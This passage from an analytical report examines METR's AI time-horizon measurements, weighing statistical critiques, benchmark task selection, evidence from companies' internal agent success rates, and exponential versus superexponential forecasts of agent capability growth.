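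Nguyen and Fithian's second version uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of every AI that attempted it. The spline gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and individual tasks or whole families of tasks can be harder or easier than that average. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less evidence than single runs on eight tasks.

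The spline is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. On average, both versions did better than METR's best straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizons for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, but for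 the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The flat stretch therefore distorts the middle of the chart. A doubling time calculated while the leading models were crossing that stretch could be badly misleading, but the long-run slope also depends on the two ends of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method and METR's both estimate each model's horizon without using its release date, so neither assumes a pattern over time.

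Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, instead of its horizon. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's method may in effect measure general ability on its task set and express the result in minutes. This supports the view that progress has been steady, but a forecaster who uses a one-month horizon as a threshold also needs the conversion to minutes to be accurate.

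The tasks in TH1.1 stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks are almost equally hard for AI, the horizon will jump quickly from a week to a month, but it will stall if difficulty rises steeply over that range. Either could happen even if underlying ability grew at a constant rate, and a forecaster looking only at METR's chart could mistake it for a change in the pace of progress.

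### Success rates above 50%

For many purposes an agent that succeeds half the time is of little use. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for working out horizons at higher success rates. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The probability of success on a task of *m* minutes is then

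*p* = 0.5^(*m*/*h*₅₀)

so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. This would explain why an agent with a one-day horizon can't do two days' work simply by doing one day's work twice. Its chance of getting through both days is only 25%.

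Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

*h*ₚ = *h*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

Under Ord's rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The table compares the rule with METR's logistic curve, using the 50% and 80% horizons METR reported for GPT-5 at its release.

| Chance of success | METR's curve | Ord's half-life rule |
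|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 h 46 min | 4 h 34 min |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 30 sec | 2 min |

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every four months, the delay would be about two years. Horizons at every success rate would double at the same pace, which matches what METR found for the 50% and 80% horizons.

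Ord judged that his half-life rule fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two, but he did not test this formally. He later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that an agent's chance of failing falls as it gets further into a task. Agents therefore do better than the rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

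Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent *k* to Ord's formula:

*p* = 0.5^((*m*/*h*₅₀)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life rule. Hamilton's estimates for leading models were between about 0.6 and 0.9, which would make the 99% horizon 110 to nearly 1,200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Even if Hamilton's curve is right, agents may not become more dependable as they work. Ord pointed out earlier that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Agents still working after several hours would then mostly be on the easier tasks, and the average failure rate would fall even if the rate for each task stayed constant.

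Kwa thinks METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon. If errors made even 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR's 80% horizons come from the same curve as its 50% horizons, so a model's results on very hard tasks can affect both. In the modelling analysis, Barry found that results on very easy tasks can also distort both figures. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take people a minute or less, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. They therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had only improved.

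Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen task families. Most of these changes left the 50% horizons inside METR's published intervals. Because they affect the newest and strongest models most, they would make recent growth in the 50% horizon look a little slower.

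In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. He distinguished an agent's chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from its chance on a random task of that length. Some tasks are much harder than their length suggests, and these lower the average success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, and he considers the figure for random tasks more useful.

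Moss's correction would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. His two figures differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as he estimated, the 80% horizon would reach one month of work in October 2030 instead of February 2029.

Kwa and Barry both replied under the post. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length together, including the unusually hard ones, so its results should already be close to Moss's figure for random tasks. Moss conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly but still doubted that it gave the random-task figure. Barry had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and his 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

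Two statisticians using similar methods on the same tasks reached 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten. Moss thought any answer would, for now, depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor basis for a forecast threshold.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's horizons are too short because they use the same success rate for tasks of every length, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, as Ord noted, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of twelve hours. The alternative is to define the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below that of people. If agents are catching up with people faster on long tasks than on short ones, this horizon would grow faster than METR's, so the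 objection applies to the doubling time as well as the level.

This alternative depends even more on the people METR tested. Kwa says many of them failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes human performance look worse than it is and easier for an AI to match. A comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defends the approach but accepts that the horizons it produces are quite sensitive to the human results. The estimated date of human-level performance moved from early to late 2026 when stronger human performance was assumed.

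### The choice of tasks and the possibility of gaming

Nathan Witkin made a broader criticism in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. He called the tasks contrived and unrealistic, and credited METR with admitting this. He also said the human times came from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. He is right that the sample is small. A biased sample would mainly affect the level of the horizons rather than their growth rate, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

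The choice of tasks could also affect the slope. Kwa says that METR mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two, and accepts that this could introduce a selection bias. If METR chooses long tasks partly because models seem close to doing them, the next models will do better on them than on a fair sample of work of the same length. A modest change of tasks already made a difference in the switch from TH1 to TH1.1. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

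AI companies can also influence the results through training. One critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, a LessWrong post from December 2025, is about how a company might game the chart. Training can affect the results even if no company cheats, because METR's topics are also commercial priorities. Kwa adds that any task whose success a program can check can also serve as a training exercise, and that companies train their models heavily on such exercises. He says METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own exercises to avoid overstating real-world performance entirely, and that this is hard to do.

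Barry looked for one form of gaming by comparing METR's private tasks with the roughly 15% that are public. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from four RE-Bench research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

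Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. All four problems involve optimising something, and the model does well at that kind of work elsewhere too. Barry concluded that the result probably shows how much a few tasks can change a model's measured horizon. His comparison can show whether a model has seen particular tasks, but not whether it was trained on other problems of the same type, because that training would improve results on the private tasks too.

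Training of that type would shorten the measured doubling time, since companies have done more of it with recent models. If it made Opus 4.6's horizon four times longer and had no effect on GPT-4's, the horizon without it would have reached three hours by February 2026, instead of 12. That is 5.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 6.2 months, compared with 4.6 months on METR's figures. Training aimed at similar problems could therefore explain much of the apparent speedup over the original seven-month trend. It could not plausibly explain the growth as a whole, because the horizon rose about 200-fold between the two models.

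METR's supporters often point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin, replying to a reader at Transformer, argued that these benchmarks share the same faults. He said that many rely on guesses of how long the tasks take humans, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that companies tune their models aggressively for all of them. To the extent he is right, agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence that any one of them shows the correct rate of progress.

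### Whether capability has a natural scale

In an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis objects to treating time horizons as amounts of capability. A student who gets six questions out of ten right isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Time horizons, unlike exam scores, have proper units, but an agent with twice the horizon still isn't necessarily twice as capable. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5 (a horizon of about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

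Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential because the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. An AI that improves by equal steps would then show an exponentially growing horizon. He finds that with each doubling of the horizon, the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by a nearly constant amount, about six percentage points. The same results could therefore be charted as linear improvement.

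This argument counts against the inference that AI itself is becoming exponentially more capable, but it doesn't change the measured horizons or their doubling time. Forecasting when agents will complete month-long tasks doesn't require that inference, but it does require a scale that extends beyond the existing tasks. A horizon can in principle keep growing, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100%.

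Lewis also has a more specific doubt about the speedup in 2024. If the longer HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short SWAA tasks do, steady progress would appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks. The 2023–2025 trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted without the short tasks was about 20% steeper than the full trend, as Lewis would expect. But Barry found that leaving out the short tasks changed individual horizons by less than 10%. A 20% difference is also too small to explain the whole change on TH1.1, where the trend since 2023 is about 50% steeper than the trend since 2019.

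## What the measured horizon says about real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would describe only the kind of task in METR's set. To forecast when AI will take over research, we also need to know how agents do on the work companies give them. There is fairly strong evidence that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. Their rate of improvement matters more to the forecast, but it is far less clear whether that is also slower on real work.

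### Why the test tasks are cleaner than jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program scores the results. This makes the comparison between people and agents fair. But as METR points out, real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. It also tends to involve other people, and often no program could score the results.

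Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how the benchmark tasks differ from real work. They listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change while the agent is working, and unstated standards of success. Each HCAST and RE-Bench task got one point for every feature it had. The average was 3.2 points, and no task had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

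Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If this pattern continued, their success rate on a research paper with a messiness score of 9 would be 47 percentage points lower than on the average test task, which would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 3%. But none of the test tasks were that messy, so the relationship may not hold that far.

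Kwa and colleagues also took problems that METR's staff had already fixed in METR's own code and gave them to outside contractors who didn't know the code. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. METR tried this on only a few problems, but the difference is large. By this comparison, an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do work that would take someone familiar with the project between 27 minutes and an hour and a half.

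This is partly a matter of units. The agent's ability doesn't depend on whose working time is used to measure a task, but a forecaster who reads "eight hours" as an experienced employee's working day will expect too much of the agent.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons on nine benchmarks, most of them outside METR's own task set. The benchmarks covered mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming, operating a computer through its screen, understanding videos and driving a car. Few of them came with timed human attempts, so METR's estimates of human time were rougher than for its own tasks.

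The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, at most a few minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Most jobs need more than one of these abilities. An agent that can write a day's worth of analysis code but fails after two minutes on a booking website can't do a job that requires both, unless someone rebuilds the website or takes over the booking. The software horizon therefore gives little indication of when AI could replace, say, an office administrator.

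### When people judge the code

Automatic scoring can also overstate agents' ability in software itself. In August 2025 METR published *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read the passing code and found none of it good enough to add to the projects without changes. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that would be hard to maintain.

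The reviewers estimated that repairing a passing attempt would take a developer 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time the whole task would take. Counting such an attempt as either a success or a failure is therefore inaccurate, because the agent has saved the developer most of the work but not all of it.

METR repeated the exercise with later models in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed about 300 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. They would have rejected roughly half of the PRs that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate is adjusted for the fact that the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had accepted.

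The agents in this study couldn't revise their first drafts in response to comments, as human programmers normally do. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of comments. The result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do. It does show that code that passes a benchmark is often not finished work, which matters to a forecaster who reads the 50% horizon as the length of job that an agent can complete unaided half the time.

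### Whether agents make developers faster

METR has also directly measured how AI affects working programmers. In its first randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

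The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. At the time, the best models had horizons of around an hour on METR's tasks, and the developers' tasks took about two hours on average.

The two findings are compatible. These developers knew their code very well, an advantage METR's contractors lacked, and their projects had high standards for accepting changes. An agent that does half of a task adequately can still slow such a developer down, because they have to write the instructions, wait, read the result and repair it.

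METR began a larger trial later in 2025. By autumn, about 40 developers had completed around 300 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In the results from February 2026, developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up substantially, and that the raw data probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to join the trial, or kept out tasks they expected AI to help with, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it. Others ran several agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their output. METR considers the design unreliable for these reasons.

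The move from a slowdown to a probable speedup took less than a year, but it can't be converted into a doubling time. This is because a person working with an agent may save time on a task the agent could never finish alone, or lose time on one the agent could finish.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to success, works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can check whether the model succeeded. The choice of a research direction is harder to verify, because it may take months to learn whether it was good, and even then researchers may disagree.

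METR saw signs of this weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR, 2026). It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in the software tasks.

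In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on tasks that test judgment more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". According to Newsroom America, the researchers still didn't consider any of the designs useful. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use.

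Models did worse than people at another task, rating philosophical arguments. METR had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its pre-release testing of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Rating an argument is a narrow skill, but it resembles deciding which of several plausible lines of reasoning deserves an experiment, which is a large part of research.

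OpenAI employees describe a similar weakness. In interviews summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

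A model with poor judgment can still make rapid progress on other work. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but it wasn't certain. A forecaster who relies only on the task horizon would miss the reason for that doubt.

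### What OpenAI's records show

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. These are real tasks, with the unstated context and vague aims that METR's task set leaves out.

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), defines a task's length as the estimated time a person would need for it. An AI agent classifies whether each attempt succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out attempts whose outcome is uncertain. So neither the human times nor the verdicts come from the kind of controlled test that METR runs. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

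The second report, from November, gives success rates without human intervention. The Rundown AI summarises them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

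Applied to the October figures, METR's logistic equation gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 13 minutes, using the geometric mean of each band (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes) for all the tasks in it. In METR's November results, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a 50% horizon of about a 40-hour work week. That is about 18 times as long, or a little over four doublings.

Much of this difference could come from whose time each organisation uses to measure task length. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, they are closer to the times of METR's staff than to those of its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. The two horizons could then describe almost the same ability, measured against different people's times. If the estimates assume a newcomer to the code, the messiness of real work has to explain nearly all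 of the difference.

### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) drew the stronger conclusion from the company data that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly overstate what agents can do at work. The 80% horizons that benchmarks imply were 33 times longer than those he derived from internal company data for OpenAI's models, and 41 times longer for Google's.

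According to Naam, benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can score, so they end up choosing clear-cut ones, even within computer science. He thinks they did the best they could before companies released data from real use, and that METR understands the problem and is working on it.

Naam also gives much larger ratios. He puts the benchmark horizon of the best model available on September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the logistic equation gives for the company's October figures, so Naam's reading of the internal data is at least plausible.

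The benchmark side of the comparison is more doubtful. METR hasn't published reliable 80% horizons for all these models, so Naam relies on a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI computes this index from many benchmarks, and the scores aren't in units of human time. Any conversion has to estimate the relationship between ECI scores and METR horizons from models that have both, then extend it to stronger models.

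METR's own trend gives a much lower figure than 26.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon did on METR's longer tasks, it would have reached about four hours by September. Four hours is about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the real gap may be large but far below 133 times. Statisticians using the same METR data have also estimated 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, so any ratio based on one of them is at least that uncertain.

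Another objection is that some of the tasks people give agents at work are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data don't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its set, but a company's records will contain them.

Impossible requests shorten the measured horizon most at high success rates. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.94 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80). If success falls with task length about as steeply as OpenAI's figures suggest, the measured horizon would then be too short by a factor of about five at 80% success, but only about 1.5 at 50%. If 20% or more of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, and its horizon at that level would be zero or close to it. Impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of a ratio of 33 at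 80% success, but little of the factor of 18 at 50%.

Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which may have better agents than its competitors. His larger ratios compare the best model from any company with agents at OpenAI or Google. Mixing companies this way is enough to make them about four times larger than the ratios that use each company's own models, and the difference isn't evidence of how the best model performs at real work.

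Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't give a time horizon. A large lead in real work is possible, but outsiders can do little to test it because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

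In a heading in the safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings agree with Naam's view of the present, but agents with a steadily growing horizon would also go through a stage like this before they could do the whole job.

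### Shorter horizons or slower growth

Naam claims that agents' horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's published success rates can support that claim or contradict it, depending on how one fits the curve. Fitting a separate logistic curve to each month allows its steepness to change. Requiring the same steepness in both months allows only the agents' overall ability to change. The results are very different:

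| Fit to OpenAI's figures | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steepness | 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate steepness | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Same steepness | 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Same steepness | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

On the first fit, agents improved quickly at long tasks but hardly became more reliable at short ones, as Naam maintains. On the second, both horizons doubled every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate METR found on its longer tasks. Data from two bands can't show which fit is right, and both bands contain tasks much longer than those the agents complete 80% of the time. Data on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would help much more.

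The change in OpenAI's mix of tasks adds to the doubt. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. But people may also have given the agents vaguer and harder tasks as they came to trust them, in which case the models improved faster than the figures suggest.

Older evidence mostly suggests similar growth on messy and tidy tasks. When Kwa and colleagues divided their longer tasks into messier and less messy halves, success rates were lower in the messier half but rose at about the same pace in both. In METR's comparison of domains, horizons for using a computer through its screen were much shorter than those for software but grew about as fast. Doubling times across the nine benchmarks in that comparison ranged from two and a half to 17 months, with a median of about four, and self-driving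 improved most slowly.

A program could still check the answers to nearly all of these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up on work that is harder to verify. METR's study of code changes is one of the few to track human judgments across several generations of models. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR considered this result only suggestive.

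Nobody has a growth rate for the work that is hardest to verify. In evaluation design, ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", which is progress, but these ratings aren't expressed in units of time. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The distinction has a large effect on dates. A factor of 32, about the size of Naam's ratio for OpenAI, is five doublings. If the factor stays constant and horizons double every seven months, agents reach any given horizon on real work 35 months after they reach it on the benchmark. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is 18 months.

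Suppose the benchmark horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. It reaches one month of work (167 hours) in summer 2027. With a constant gap of 32, the real-work horizon starts at an hour and a quarter and reaches one month around the beginning of 2029. If the real-work horizon instead doubles every seven months, it reaches one month around the beginning of 2031. The gap would widen in that case, so a forecaster who measured it in 2026 and added 18 months to the benchmark date would be two years too early.

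## Whether the growth can be expected to continue

Extending the trend line to 2035 doesn't show where growth will stop. To judge that, a forecaster has to know what has made horizons longer and how long AI companies can keep supplying it. Companies have trained their models with more computing power (compute) and found algorithms that make better use of it. Since 2024 they have also relied much more on reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

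### Compute, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked the horizon to compute and algorithms. They multiply a model's training compute *C* by a factor *A* for the quality of its algorithms, so doubling either one has the same effect. The horizon *h* is then a power of the product:

*h* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^γ

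The estimate of γ is based on comparisons between small and large models within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because each developer used the same algorithms for every size. The estimate is about 0.45, which means a developer needs 4.6 times the compute to double the horizon. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so compute alone would have doubled the horizon about once a year.

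Better algorithms account for the rest of the seven-month trend. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, which makes them about as important as compute. This estimate is rough because its 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold and γ is estimated from only two model families.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

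d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under this equation, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Steady growth in compute can't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether that speedup was real, using four measures: its own ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data for each measure. It then compared how well each curve predicted the following six months.

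On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. ECI and the mathematics index don't use human times, so errors in METR's human times can't explain the speedup on those two measures.

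WeirdML showed no speedup. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup could have gone undetected. The measures that did show a speedup are concentrated in programming and mathematics, so, as Epoch AI warns, progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

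This pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause but doesn't prove it, because companies also let models use more compute while answering over the same few months. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not establish whether progress had switched to a faster steady rate or was still accelerating.

### Three possible curves

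With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time *D*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

With superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version, each takes a fixed fraction *r* of the previous one, so the time needed for *n* doublings is

*T*(*n*) = *D* × (1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*)

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Because *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero, the total never exceeds 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon is therefore infinite after 40 months:

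*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ / (1 − *t*/40)^6.6

The table starts both curves at 40 hours, with 167 working hours in a month.

| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 months of work | 2.5 months |
| 24 | 15 months | 8 years |
| 36 | 10 years | 75,000 years |
| 39 | 17 years | 690 million years |

The curves are close after one year but far apart after three. The end date also depends heavily on the 10% reduction per doubling, since a 5% reduction gives 80 months and a 20% reduction gives 20. The formula also can't be literally true to the end, because after 100 doublings only about 46 minutes of the 40 months remain, which is too little time to train one new model, let alone infinitely many.

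Growth that levels off can follow a logistic curve, which has a ceiling *H*:

*h*(*t*) = *H* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t**)))

*k* sets how fast the curve rises, and *t** is its inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted this curve to METR's horizons and placed the inflection point at June 6, 2025, several months before the paper appeared. *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a model that separates a system's base capabilities from its reasoning capabilities, and argues that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term.

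Later measurements are strong evidence against that fit. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 3.5 hours, so the fit's ceiling was probably between three and seven hours. By November 2026 the best horizons were about 40 hours. Growth may still level off at a longer horizon, but the 2025 data evidently weren't enough to predict where.

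### Arguments for superexponential growth

One argument for superexponential growth is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. An agent that can only do tasks up to a certain length presumably lacks some skill that longer tasks require. Work that takes an hour may call for many skills that six-minute work doesn't, while ten days of work may call for few that one day's work doesn't. If the first doubling requires ten new skills, the next nine and the one after that about eight, an AI that acquires skills at a steady rate will follow the 10% curve.

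But skills also come in degrees. An agent may plan half as well as a person, then 60% as well, and keep improving without ever running out of things to learn. Skills for long tasks may also take longer to train, because there are fewer examples to learn from and each practice attempt uses more compute.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve relating human time to difficulty for AI partly tests whether longer tasks require many new skills. If they required few, the curve should flatten towards the long end. After a flat stretch that ends at 30 minutes, the curve stays close to straight up to 30 hours, so there is no sign yet that later doublings are easier. The curve provides little evidence about tasks that take months.

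The other main argument starts with a worker who notices and repairs every mistake, and so never gets stuck. Their chance of success doesn't fall to 50% at any task length, so their horizon has no limit. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, makes a related argument in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at every task length, so their horizon should eventually become infinite.

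Under Ord's half-life rule, halving an agent's failure rate doubles its horizon. If the failure rate halves every four months, the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. For the horizon to become infinite by a particular date, the failure rate must reach zero by then, perhaps because the agent starts to repair every error before it ruins the work.

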